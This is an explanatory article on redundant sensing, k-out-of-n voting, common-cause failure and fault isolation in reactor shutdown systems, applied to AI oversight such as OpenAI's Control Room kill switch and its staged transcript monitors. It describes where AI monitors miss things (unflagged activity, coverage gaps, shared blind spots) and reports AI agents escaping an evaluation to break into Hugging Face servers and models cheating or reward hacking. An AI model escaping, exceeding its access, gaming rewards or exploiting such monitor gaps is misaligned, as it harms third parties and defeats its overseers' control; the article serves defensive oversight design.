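# Fault isolation and redundant sensing for AI oversight and shutdown systems

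## How monitors, voting and shutdown devices fit together

A shutdown system is a set of instruments, logic and switches that stops a machine when its operation becomes dangerous. Nuclear reactors and chemical plants have had such systems for decades, and OpenAI now runs one for the AI models in its research clusters. All of them depend on monitors, or sensors, which observe the machine and report to the device that can stop it. A monitor can be a thermometer or an AI model that reads another AI model's transcripts.

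Any monitor can fail, so designers install several and combine their reports, a practice called redundant sensing. Fault isolation means working out which monitor has failed and excluding its reading. Both practices assume that the monitors will not all fail together. This assumption is often wrong, so most of the subject concerns when adding monitors improves reliability. Four thermometers with the same manufacturing defect may be little more useful than one, and four copies of one AI model may share every blind spot.

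### From a thermometer to the control rods

In a pressurised water reactor, water carries heat away from the core through large pipes. If the water leaves the core too hot, the reactor should stop. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how this works in Babcock & Wilcox reactors. The system has four channels, each with its own thermometer. A channel is one complete path from a monitor to the logic that combines the monitors' reports.

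The thermometer sits in a well in the pipe, and its electrical resistance changes with temperature. A circuit in a cabinet converts the resistance into a voltage, and a comparator (a "bistable") checks that voltage against a fixed setpoint equivalent to 644°F (340°C). If the voltage exceeds the setpoint, the comparator opens a contact and cuts the current to the channel's trip relay. That relay and four smaller ones, one for each channel, then de-energize, which sends the stop request to the logic of all four channels.

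On the way, the signal crosses an isolation barrier, which stops a fault in one part from spreading to another. A relay is a simple isolation barrier in which a coil in one circuit moves a contact in a second circuit, with no electrical connection between the two. It passes on the call for a stop but generally blocks a short circuit. The design also has buffer amplifiers between the safety circuits and the plant's ordinary equipment. A later version sends those signals as light through fibre-optic cable. Each channel has its own electrical supply.

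The channels feed into the voter, the logic that combines them into one decision. Here the voter is a set of contacts, wired so that any two of the four channels can cut the current to the coils of the circuit breakers. The breakers then open, the control rod drives lose power and the rods fall into the core. An automatic stop of this kind is called a trip. The voting arrangement is 2-out-of-4, or 2oo4; in general, a k-out-of-n system stops when at least k of its n channels signal a stop.

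The voter counts how many channels have tripped, regardless of which measurement tripped them. Each channel also checks pressure, coolant flow, neutron power and several other quantities, and any of these checks can open the same chain of contacts. A false temperature reading in one channel and an unrelated false pressure reading in another are therefore enough to shut down a healthy reactor.

### The same chain for an AI agent

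An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out tasks, for example by writing and running code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the service OpenAI uses to stop its research agents. Every research job obtains an identifier from Control Room. With each request for model output, the job sends this identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks that the job is still authorised. If the monitoring system finds reason to stop the job, it sends Control Room a termination request with that identifier. The engine then refuses the job's further requests. The job's own code can keep running, but it gets no more output from the model.

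The monitor in this chain is a second AI model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It corresponds to the thermometer in the reactor, and the inference engine's refusal corresponds to the breakers. The chain also has a barrier between the stop and the job's own code. The stop takes effect in the inference engine because researchers often change the job's code and OpenAI considers that code an unsuitable place for a critical protection.

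The voter has no close equivalent in OpenAI's system. OpenAI's monitors run in sequence, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Lightweight classifiers screen the activity first, a reviewing model reads what they flag, and an investigating model examines what the reviewer flags. If one channel in a reactor misses a danger, three others can still detect it. In OpenAI's sequence, activity that the classifiers don't flag normally goes no further, so the later stages can correct false alarms but not misses. OpenAI partly makes up for this by sending a random 5% of the unflagged activity to the reviewer. Frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, skip the classifiers.

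### Two ways to fail

A protection system can fail to trigger a stop when one is needed (a failure on demand) or trigger one when none is needed (a spurious trip). Under the design criteria that the NRC lists, no single failure may prevent a protective action. A single failure also may not cause an unnecessary protective action, but the first rule takes priority where the two conflict.

Moving the setpoint makes one of the two failures less likely and the other more likely. If an engineer lowers it from 644°F towards the normal operating temperature, the reactor stops sooner when it overheats, but harmless fluctuations also begin to reach the setpoint. The threshold of an AI classifier works the same way. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sets its first screen to catch as many possible problems as it can and accepts the resulting false alarms.

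Voting brings the same trade-off. If either of two channels can stop the system (1oo2), one false reading causes a spurious trip. If both must agree (2oo2), one dead channel causes a failure on demand. Some Babcock & Wilcox reactors have a two-channel backup shutdown system, and its designers chose 2oo2 specifically to prevent spurious trips. This was acceptable because the backup matters only after the main system has failed.

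Adding channels eases the conflict. In a 2oo4 arrangement, two of the four channels must call for a shutdown, so one false call does not stop the reactor, and if one channel dies, any two of the other three can still stop it. Spare channels also let technicians test one channel while the plant runs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* lists this benefit along with avoiding needless shutdowns. Probability formulas give the size of the gain from each arrangement, but they hold only to the extent that the channels fail independently.

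People are also part of the arrangement, and the rule they follow in doubtful cases can favor stopping or continuing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets such a rule for the most serious alerts. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule favors stopping, but the agent may still have half an hour to act while the teams investigate.

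### Faults, hidden and shared

A fault is a defect in a component, such as a thermometer that has drifted, a relay contact that has welded shut or a classifier with the wrong threshold. Some faults show at once. In the Babcock & Wilcox design, for example, current flows through every trip device during normal operation and loss of current means trip, so a dead power supply trips its own channel. A system is fail-closed if the loss of a monitor or its service blocks the work, and fail-open if the work continues. Raj reports that every request for model output is refused if the Control Room service becomes unavailable, which makes Control Room fail-closed.

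This kind of wiring does not protect against a thermometer that sticks at a normal reading, because current keeps flowing and the channel looks healthy. A monitor that reads transcripts can fail in the same way. If it stops recognising a certain kind of misconduct, it raises no alarm, just as it would if there were nothing to report.

Operators look for such faults with proof tests, which are periodic checks for failures that would otherwise stay hidden until a stop is needed. Reactor rules require a monthly proof test of each channel. A technician replaces the thermometer's signal with an artificial one and raises it until the comparator trips, which also confirms that the setpoint is correct. The artificial signal enters the circuit after the thermometer, so this test doesn't check the thermometer itself. Staff check the readings by comparing the four channels with one another. Another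 test checks all six pairs of channels that could produce a trip.

That comparison is useless if all four thermometers have drifted by the same amount. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several channels fail for the same reason, such as a design error, a bad calibration procedure, a fire or a software update. Adding identical channels does little to prevent it. The usual remedy is diversity, which means using channels that differ in principle, design, maker or source of information, so that they share fewer causes of failure. US regulations require pressurised water reactors of this design to have a second shutdown system that is diverse from the first. According to the NRC, the required independence covers everything from the sensor's output to the interruption of power to the rods, but not the sensors themselves.

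Fault isolation, one of two meanings of "isolation" in this field, is finding the faulty monitor and excluding its reading. In the reactor, a technician does this with a key switch that puts the channel into bypass. The channel can then no longer call for a stop, and the vote becomes 2-out-of-3. An alarm stays on in the control room, and an interlock prevents anyone from bypassing a second channel. If the technician instead pulls a module out without the bypass, the channel counts as a call for a stop, and any one of the other three can complete the trip. The choice of how to count an excluded monitor therefore makes either missed stops or false stops more likely.

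An isolation barrier, by contrast, surrounds a monitor whether or not it is faulty. It keeps problems elsewhere from reaching the monitor, and the monitor's problems from reaching the system it serves. The second protection matters more than one might expect. In December 2024, new monitoring software degraded or took down all of OpenAI's services for more than four hours (OpenAI, 2024). A barrier does not stop wrong readings from passing through.

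### What serves as a monitor in AI oversight

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, divides AI monitoring by whether the monitor observes inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity. It also discusses hardware mechanisms that would show who is running what, where and how much. The list below adds the ordinary instruments of a data centre to these.

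| Monitor | What it observes | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript reader | An agent's messages, reasoning and tool use | Software: an AI model |
| Classifier | Text that enters or leaves a model | Software: usually a small AI model |
| Activation probe | Numerical activity inside a model as it runs | Software: a light classifier |
| Network meter | Connections and the volume of data | A software log, or a physical tap on the line |
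| Power meter | How much electricity the machines draw | Physical |
| Hardware-enabled mechanism | Which work runs on a chip, and for whom | Physical, with software of its own |
| Heartbeat | Whether a component still sends its regular signal | Software |
| Job registry | Which jobs exist and have authorisation | Software |

Transcript readers became practical once models began to reason at length in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often state in their reasoning that they intend to cheat on a task, and that a second language model can detect this. Probes do not depend on what a model writes. The interpretability company Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes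 probes that detect the signal as it occurs. A heartbeat is a regular signal that a monitor is running, and its absence triggers an alarm. The monitor may still be wrong while its heartbeat continues.

Most entries in the table are software, and several are AI models. A power meter is much cruder than a transcript reader, but the two share few causes of failure. For sensitive work, OpenAI already compares transcripts with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the monitoring system.

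These monitors only help where they are switched on. A monitor's coverage is the share of the activity needing oversight that it checks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in that evaluation, so they could not have detected the start of the escape, however accurate they were.

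### Why most of the evidence comes from other industries

Estimating how often monitors fail, and how often they fail together, requires long records of similar equipment. Such records exist for reactors, aircraft and process plants, where operators have tested this equipment on a schedule for decades and investigators have analyzed accidents in detail. Monthly tests of four channels alone give 48 channel tests per reactor per year. Studies such as *Nuclear Plant Aging Research on Reactor Protection Systems* use this operating experience to examine how wear affects the instruments that trip a reactor. OpenAI announced Control Room only in November 2026. It has not disclosed how often the system has stopped a job or how many false alerts have led to a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

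The comparison with a thermometer is limited because a transcript reader judges meaning rather than measuring a quantity. Water has a definite temperature, so engineers can check a thermometer's reading with a better instrument, and they can substitute a known voltage for a known temperature during a test. No reference instrument can determine whether an agent had permission to open a file or whether a line of reasoning amounts to a plan to deceive, and careful human reviewers may disagree about the hard cases. The task also changes with the model being monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes out its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. An error rate measured for a transcript reader on one model may therefore not hold for the next, even if nobody has changed the reader.

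## The mathematics of voting and shared failure

Engineers can calculate how much a second or third monitor improves a shutdown system's reliability if they know how often one monitor fails and how often several fail together. Test records usually give a fair estimate for single failures. Joint failures usually have the largest effect on the result, but they are rarer and much harder to estimate.

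### Majority voting among three

In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. His basic component was the "majority organ", which takes three inputs and returns the value that at least two of them share. Running three copies of a machine on the same data and passing their results through a majority organ is now called triple modular redundancy. The guidance and control system of the Apollo spacecraft used it, according to *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001).

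Let p be the probability that one copy gives the right answer. The vote is right if all three copies are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The reliability of the vote is therefore

R = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.9, R is 0.972, so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. With p = 0.99, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%. At p = 0.5 voting changes nothing, and below that it increases the error rate. If three classifiers each independently detect 40% of a certain kind of misconduct, a majority vote detects only 35%. If any one of them can raise the alarm, they detect 78%, but the system also raises the false alarms of all three.

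Von Neumann's result requires that the errors on the three lines be independent and that the lines carry the same value when everything works. If either condition fails, his only bound on the error is the sum of the error probabilities of the lines and the majority organ, which is higher than the error probability of one line alone.

The majority organ, or voter, can fail too. If each of the three copies errs with probability η and the voter with probability ε, the output errs with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). When both are 1%, the output errs 1.03% of the time, so a voter no more reliable than the copies cancels the whole gain. In a long computation that votes at every step, ε must be below 1/6, or the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann's rigorous construction needed ε below 0.73%, and he called it impractical because the number of parts roughly tripled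 with each additional layer. The formula is also a good reason to use voters as simple as the relay contacts in a reactor.

### Hidden failures and the time between tests

In von Neumann's formula, p applies to a single answer. A shutdown channel may go unused for years, and a hidden fault lasts until the next proof test. Reliability engineers therefore work with the average probability of failure on demand, which is also the fraction of time the system could not stop the machine. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), derives this probability for each voting arrangement.

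Suppose a channel develops hidden failures at a constant rate λ, and technicians test it every T hours and repair any failures they find. At time t after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. As NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics* explains, engineers usually want the average over the interval, which here is about λT/2.

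The rate λ covers only the failures that a channel's own diagnostics miss. Diagnostics typically catch 70–90% of dangerous faults in sensors and 80–99% in controllers, but often none in shutdown valves, according to *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026). A sensor with five dangerous faults per million hours and diagnostics that catch 80% of them has a λ of one per million hours.

A 1oo2 system fails only if both channels are dead. At time t the probability of this is about (λt)², and the average over the interval is

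(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3

Squaring the single-channel average gives (λT)²/4, which is too low because technicians test both channels on the same day. Both are therefore most likely to be in a failed state during the same weeks, just before the next test.

The averages for the other arrangements come from counting the sets of dead channels that cause failure. A 2oo2 system fails if either channel is dead, so its average is 2 × λT/2 = λT. A 2oo3 system fails if any two channels are dead. There are three such pairs, each with an average of (λT)²/3, so the total is (λT)². A 2oo4 system fails if any three channels are dead. There are four such triples, each with an average of (λT)³/4, so the total is (λT)³. In general, a k-out-of-n system fails once m = n − k + 1 channels are dead, and its average is the number of ways to choose m channels from n, multiplied by (λT)ᵐ/(m + 1).

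If each channel has a hidden failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure every 114 years, and is tested yearly, then T = 8,760 hours and λT = 0.00876. A single channel then has a probability of failure on demand of 4.4×10⁻³, equivalent to about 38 hours a year without protection. If the channels fail independently, the probability falls to 2.6×10⁻⁵ for 1oo2 (about 13 minutes a year), 7.7×10⁻⁵ for 2oo3 (about 40 minutes) and 6.7×10⁻⁷ for 2oo4 (about 21 seconds).

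### The price in false stops

Not every designer chooses 1oo2 or 1oo3, because these arrangements reduce missed stops but cause more false ones. False stops interrupt production and can also make a plant less safe. Ye (2020) points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that frequent false stops erode operators' trust until they bypass the system, and that every restart is another chance for human error.

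The rate of spurious trips is calculated in a similar way to missed stops. Let s be the rate at which one channel makes false calls for a stop, and r the average time that staff take to repair the channel. The repair time replaces the test interval because staff can usually detect a false call without a test. In a 1oo2 system any false call stops the machine, so the rate of spurious trips is 2s. In a 2oo3 system, one channel must make a false call while another is already making one. The three channels make false calls at a total rate of 3s, and the probability that one of the other two is already making one is about 2sr, so the rate of spurious trips is about 6s²r.

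| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Rate of spurious trips | Dead channels tolerated | False calls tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λT/2 | s | 0 | 0 |
| 1oo2 | (λT)²/3 | 2s | 1 | 0 |
| 2oo2 | λT | 2s²r | 0 | 1 |
| 2oo3 | (λT)² | 6s²r | 1 | 1 |
| 2oo4 | (λT)³ | 12s²r | 2 | 1 |

Lundteigen and Rausand give the rule behind the last two columns in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*: a k-out-of-n system tolerates n − k dead channels and k − 1 false calls. To tolerate one of each, k must be at least 2 and n at least 3. This makes 2oo3 the smallest arrangement that survives a single fault of either kind, which is why designers choose it so often. Its probability of failure on demand is three times that of 1oo2, but a single false call no longer stops the plant. A 2oo4 system also survives a second dead channel, but it needs one more instrument than 2oo3 and has twice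 the rate of spurious trips.

Even specialists make mistakes about spurious trips. Ye found that a technical report by the instrumentation society ISA gives the wrong spurious-trip formula for two-out-of-four (2oo4) voting, because the formula doesn't account for the system needing three channels free of false calls to keep running.

Some false stops involve no fault. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a flame detector that reacts to reflected sunlight, or to a real flame from a welder's torch. Repairs do not prevent these stops, and extra detectors help only if the same light does not reach all of them.

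### When one channel is out for repair

Suppose technicians take one channel of a 2oo3 system out of service. If the voter treats the missing channel as sending a stop signal, a signal from either remaining channel triggers the stop, so the two form a 1oo2 system. If the voter treats the missing channel as sending no stop signal, both remaining channels must send one, so they form a 2oo2 system.

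With the numbers above and no shared causes of failure, the two remaining channels are about 340 times as likely to miss a needed stop when voting 2oo2 as when voting 1oo2, and twice as likely as a single channel. Lundteigen therefore lists an automatic change from 2oo3 to 1oo2, once diagnostics find a fault, among the measures that make a design fail-safe. However, a false call from either remaining channel during the repair then stops the plant.

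This trade-off is the practical reason for a fourth channel. When one of the reactor's four channels is bypassed, the other three still vote 2oo3 and tolerate one fault of either kind. A plant with only three channels must give up one of the two protections whenever it repairs a channel.

The length of the repair matters as well. Lundteigen and Rausand work through a 1oo2 system that takes a month to repair, as might happen with seabed equipment. If the crew disconnects both channels for the whole repair, this adds 1.46×10⁻³ to the average probability of failure on demand, 57 times the contribution from hidden failures. If the crew isolates only the dead channel, the repair adds less than 4×10⁻⁵. If the plant stops during the repair, it adds nothing. Their *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* makes the general point that the risk during a repair depends on the operating philosophy, so it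 can't be determined from the wiring diagram alone.

### The beta factor

So far we have assumed that channels fail independently. The most common way to include shared causes is still the beta-factor model, which the engineer K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the model as splitting a channel's failure rate into a share β, from causes that strike all channels at once, and a share 1 − β, from independent failures.

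The shared part behaves like one extra component on which the whole group depends. Its failures occur at rate βλ and, like those of any single channel, stay hidden for half a test interval on average. They contribute βλT/2, whatever the voting arrangement:

1oo2: [(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2

2oo3: [(1 − β)λT]² + βλT/2

With β = 5% and the same λ and T as before, the shared term is 2.2×10⁻⁴.

| Arrangement | Without shared causes | With β = 5% | Part due to shared causes |
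|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 4.4×10⁻³ | 4.4×10⁻³ | not applicable |
| 1oo2 | 2.6×10⁻⁵ | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | 90% |
| 2oo3 | 7.7×10⁻⁵ | 2.9×10⁻⁴ | 76% |
| 2oo4 | 6.7×10⁻⁷ | 2.2×10⁻⁴ | over 99% |

Moving from 2oo3 to 2oo4 makes a missed stop 114 times less likely if the channels share no causes of failure, but only about a quarter less likely if they do. With shared causes, adding more channels cannot bring the total probability of a missed stop below 2.2×10⁻⁴.

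That floor is β times the figure for a single channel. Redundancy can therefore improve on a single channel by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 if β is 5% and 10 if β is 10%. If every failure is shared, redundancy brings no improvement. A related measure, the effective number of monitors, expresses the same limit for monitors whose judgments are correlated.

More reliable components do not remove the problem of shared failure. In a 2oo3 system, the shared term exceeds the independent one once β is larger than about 2λT, which is 1.75% here. If each channel became ten times more reliable, that threshold would fall below 0.2%. This fits the experience of aviation, where Hitt and Mulcare wrote in 2001 that common-cause failures had replaced physical hardware faults as the major threat to safety-critical systems.

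A smaller β and a shorter T both lower the floor. Testing monthly instead of yearly cuts the 1oo2 total from 2.4×10⁻⁴ to 1.8×10⁻⁵, far more than any extra channel could. More frequent testing helps only if the tests can reveal the shared fault. If technicians check every channel against the same miscalibrated instrument, every channel will pass.

Fleming's model crudely treats every shared cause as disabling all channels, when in practice one often disables only two out of three. The Norwegian PDS method corrects this by multiplying the shared term by a factor that depends on the vote. Rausand and Lundteigen give the factors as 1.0 for 1oo2, 0.5 for 1oo3, 2.0 for 2oo3 and 1.1 for 2oo4. The 2oo3 factor is high because a shared cause that disables any two channels defeats the vote. Groot's *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025) likewise uses a shared term for 2oo3 that is twice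 the one for 1oo2.

With the correction, the probability of a missed stop in the running example rises to about 5.1×10⁻⁴ for 2oo3 and stays near 2.4×10⁻⁴ for 2oo4, so adding the fourth channel roughly halves it. This is a larger reduction than Fleming's model suggests, but far less than the factor of 114. The correction factors rest on expert judgment, in particular on the assumption that when a shared cause has disabled two channels, the third also fails in half of the cases.

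False stops can also have shared causes. Suppose s is 10⁻⁶ per hour and repairs take a day. The independent formula for 2oo3 gives one spurious trip in about 800,000 years. If 5% of each channel's false stops have a shared cause, the figure becomes one in about 2,300 years. This percentage can differ from the one for missed stops. A stuck valve actuator, for example, can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close when it shouldn't.

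### How engineers estimate β

Since the total is nearly proportional to β, such a calculation is about as accurate as the estimate of β. Rausand and Lundteigen list expert judgment, checklists and field data as sources for that estimate.

Assessors use checklists to find coupling factors, the features that expose several channels to the same cause of failure, such as a common design, common software, the same maintenance crew or the same room. In a checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987, an assessor grades eight factors, including separation, similarity, procedures and training. Each grade carries points, and the total determines β, which ranges from 0.1% if every factor gets the best grade to 30% if every factor gets the worst. The checklist in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 yes-or-no questions and gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors.

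According to Rausand and Lundteigen, many questions in the IEC checklist are so ambiguous that even the equipment's designers struggle to answer them, and the standard doesn't explain the scores. An operator who improves one or two items may see no change in β. The checklist also gives high credit for diversity, which some industries avoid because a mixture of equipment makes maintenance errors more likely. In the running example, raising β across the range the standard allows for sensors raises the 1oo2 result from 6.9×10⁻⁵ to 4.6×10⁻⁴, nearly a factor of seven. The difference between 1oo2 and 2oo3 is much smaller.

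Field data would be better, but shared failures are rare. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a site with 25 components, each with two hidden failures per million hours, should find a failed one about every second year. If β is 5%, one in twenty of those failures is shared, so the site can expect to wait more than 40 years for its first shared failure. Operators therefore have to pool their records. The nuclear industry has done this since 1994 through an international data exchange, and reactor records now provide measured values for the share of failures that are shared. These values reflect the equipment and maintenance of the plants that supplied the data, so an engineer who applies them elsewhere is again using judgment.

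Another approach models the shared causes directly, as shocks that hit the whole group and disable each channel with some probability. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, each shock disables a given channel 20% of the time. It then disables all three channels 0.8% of the time and at least two 10.4% of the time, so a shock is thirteen times as likely to disable a 2oo3 system as a 1oo3 system. The frequency of shocks is hard to measure, because someone must also record the ones that did no damage.

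Diverse channels are harder still to model because Fleming defined β for identical channels. The independent term for two different instruments is λ₁λ₂T²/3. For the shared term, engineers extend β to mixed groups by using the geometric mean of the failure rates, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider adequate only if the rates are similar. No one has calibrated β for channels as different as a power meter and a transcript reader.

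### Imperfect tests and changing rates

The formulas also rest on the assumption that a proof test finds every hidden fault and leaves the channel as good as new. Real tests often don't; the monthly reactor test, for example, leaves out the thermometer. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) therefore adds to its formulas the "residual" failures that an incomplete test leaves behind.

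Suppose the yearly test in the running example finds 90% of hidden faults, and the other 10% remain until the operator replaces the channel after 20 years. The undetected faults alone contribute 0.1λ × 175,200/2, or 8.8×10⁻³, which is twice the original figure for a single channel. The total is nearly three times the value given by the simple formula.

If technicians test two channels alternately, six months apart, each test can also reveal a fault that has struck both. *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum* (Krcal and Bäckström, 2014) finds that such staggered testing can reduce the average probability of a shared failure of k channels by a factor of up to k. For two channels, this can halve the dominant term without new equipment. It requires staff to test the other channels immediately whenever one fails its test. The full reduction also assumes that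 a passed test rules out every shared failure involving that channel, and the paper discusses a more cautious assumption that gives a smaller reduction.

Finally, λ has to be constant. This is a reasonable assumption for electronic parts that are neither new nor worn out, but a poor one for software, because an update can break every copy at once.

### Byzantine faults

All these formulas assume that a channel is either working or not, and that it sends the same report to every recipient. Some faults break the second assumption. A faulty unit may send "stop" to one computer and "continue" to another, so that two healthy computers reach different decisions. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a thought experiment in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

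In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that three units cannot cope with one such fault if they exchange ordinary messages. Let unit A send an order to B and C, which then compare notes:

- In one case A is healthy and orders both to stop, but C is faulty and tells B that the order was "continue".
- In the other case A is faulty. It orders B to stop and C to continue, and C reports this truthfully to B.

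B receives the same messages in both cases. It must stop in the case where A is healthy, so it must also stop when A is faulty. By the same reasoning, C must follow its order to continue, so the two healthy units act differently.

The result extends to any number of faults. If 3f units could tolerate f faults, three units could each simulate f of those units and so tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Tolerating f faults therefore requires at least 3f + 1 units, and Lamport and colleagues give a procedure that works with this number.

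With four units and one fault, unit A sends its order to the other three, and each of them relays what it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If A is healthy, each of the others receives at most one false value, so its majority is right. If A is faulty, the other three are healthy and hold the same three values, so they at least make the same choice. This takes nine messages. Tolerating two faults takes seven units and 156 messages per order.

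This requirement is stricter than the one for a simple majority, where a single voter that receives one report from each channel can outvote f faulty channels if there are 2f + 1 in total. The extra units are needed when several voters must reach the same decision, for example when each of many servers decides for itself whether a job may continue. The procedure also requires that messages arrive unaltered, that recipients know who sent them, and that missing messages can be detected. If senders can use unforgeable signatures, the 3f + 1 limit no longer applies, because a unit that sends contradictory orders leaves signed proof of both.

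Hardware damage alone can cause Byzantine faults, with no malice or software involved. NASA's *Test Stories* describes experiments in which researchers bombarded the chips of a vehicle data network with heavy ions. Some of the damaged chips began transmitting slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted these messages and chips with slow clocks rejected them, so the network split into two groups that stopped communicating with each other.

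A similar fault occurred on 13 May 2008, as crews loaded fuel into a space shuttle for mission STS-124. One of the shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the others, and three seconds later a second one did. The launch team stopped the countdown. During troubleshooting the last two computers also diverged, so that all four disagreed. All four were working properly, but a diode had cracked in a unit that passed data to them, and only the more sensitive receivers could read the weakened signal. NASA notes that four computers were enough to tolerate this fault. The defect was in the logic meant to detect and isolate faulty units, which its designers had not built for faults of this kind.

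## Designs that detect a faulty sensor and contain it

Voting can keep a machine safe while one sensor is wrong, but it does not remove the fault. A 2oo3 system with one dead channel works as a 2oo2 system until someone notices the fault. Designers therefore add checks that find a faulty sensor so the system can exclude it, and barriers that limit the damage from faults the checks miss.

### Checks on a single sensor

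*A review of fault types and analytical and hardware redundancy* (Domajnko, 2024) lists the common ways sensors fail. A bias is a constant error that appears suddenly, and a drift is an error that grows slowly. A gain fault gives the readings the wrong scale. Sensors can also become noisy, develop a short or open circuit, or fail completely, so that their output is unrelated to the quantity they should measure.

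A range check rejects readings that a working instrument could not produce. Many industrial sensors report by sending a current of between 4 and 20 milliamperes, where 4 stands for the bottom of the scale. A cut wire carries no current, so the receiver can distinguish it from a true reading of zero. But a range check can't catch a wrong reading that is within range, such as a gauge that shows 60% when the tank is half full.

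A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before. If the pumps can raise the level by at most 1 percentage point per second, a jump of 20 points in one second looks like an error. The limit also has to allow for accidents, because a burst pipe can change a reading faster than any pump. If the limit is too tight, the check would reject a working sensor during the accident, when its reading matters most.

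A stuck-value check flags a reading that has stopped changing. Healthy signals fluctuate slightly, so a reading that stays exactly the same for ten minutes probably comes from a frozen instrument or data link. However, a completely failed sensor can also produce a constant value with added noise, as Domajnko notes, and that output passes the check.

Many instruments also test their own memory, power supply and circuits. A watchdog timer checks that a program is still running. The program has to reset the timer at regular intervals, and if the countdown reaches zero, the timer restarts the unit or switches its output to a safe state. If a background routine does the resetting, the timer never expires, even when the routine that takes the measurements has hung. A heartbeat, which is a regular signal that a unit is running, has the same weakness. It is more useful if it includes the result of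 a known test, such as the score that a transcript reader gives to a planted example of misconduct.

### Why two sensors are not enough

Suppose two gauges measure the water level in a boiler. Gauge A reads 50.5% and gauge B reads 58%, although healthy gauges never differ by more than 3 points. At least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. The operator could always act on the more dangerous reading, but then a single gauge falsely showing a dangerous level would stop the boiler.

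A third gauge usually shows which one is faulty. If gauge C reads 51%, A and C differ by only 0.5 points, while B differs from A by 7.5 and from C by 7. Both failed comparisons involve B, so B is probably the faulty gauge. The Westinghouse patent *Fault tolerant signal validation for feedwater control system*, by Erin, Catullo and colleagues, applies this pairwise test to the water gauges of a reactor's steam generators.

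Another common method compares each sensor's reading with the median of the group. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* (Dowell, 2021) gives an example from process plants in which an alarm sounds if a sensor differs from the median by more than 5% for more than five minutes, and technicians then have 72 hours to repair the sensor.

Both methods fail if two sensors are wrong in the same way. If A and C had drifted together, the same comparisons would have flagged B, the only accurate gauge, as faulty. Accident investigators have found this pattern on airliners.

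### A model in place of a third sensor

A calculation can sometimes take the place of the third gauge. This is called analytical redundancy: a model predicts what the sensor should read, and the system tests the difference, known as the residual:

r = measured − predicted

In the boiler, the model can be a water balance. Suppose A and B last agreed two minutes ago, at 50%. Since then, 500 kg of water has entered and 495 kg of steam has left each second, so the boiler has gained 600 kg. That raises the level in this boiler by 1 point, so the model predicts 51%. The residual is −0.5 for A and +7 for B. With a threshold of 3 points, the system excludes B.

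The prediction depends on instruments too. If the meter for incoming water reads 1% too high, the model adds 5 kg per second of water that never entered. This shifts the prediction by 1 point after two minutes and by 30 points after an hour. Engineers therefore keep correcting the model with the sensors' own readings, often using a Kalman filter, which weighs each prediction against the new measurement. But if a sensor drifts slowly enough, these corrections can make the model drift with it, which keeps the residual small.

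If gauges A and B agree with each other but not with the model, the gauges may be right. A leaking boiler, for example, loses water that the balance doesn't count, so both gauges would show a large negative residual. If the system excluded them, it would discard its evidence of the leak. The model is useful for deciding which of two conflicting sensors to trust, but a mismatch with the model is a poor reason to overrule sensors that agree.

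Some methods learn the normal relationships between sensors from data instead of deriving them from physical laws. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses principal component analysis to monitor a simulated chemical plant where AI agents do the work of human operators. The method takes 42 quantities, including temperatures, pressures and controller outputs, and finds 23 combined patterns that account for 95.6% of their variation in normal operation. It then reconstructs each new set of readings from those patterns and calculates Q, the sum of the squared differences between the actual and reconstructed readings. The monitor reports a fault if Q exceeds its limit in three consecutive samples, taken 30 seconds apart.

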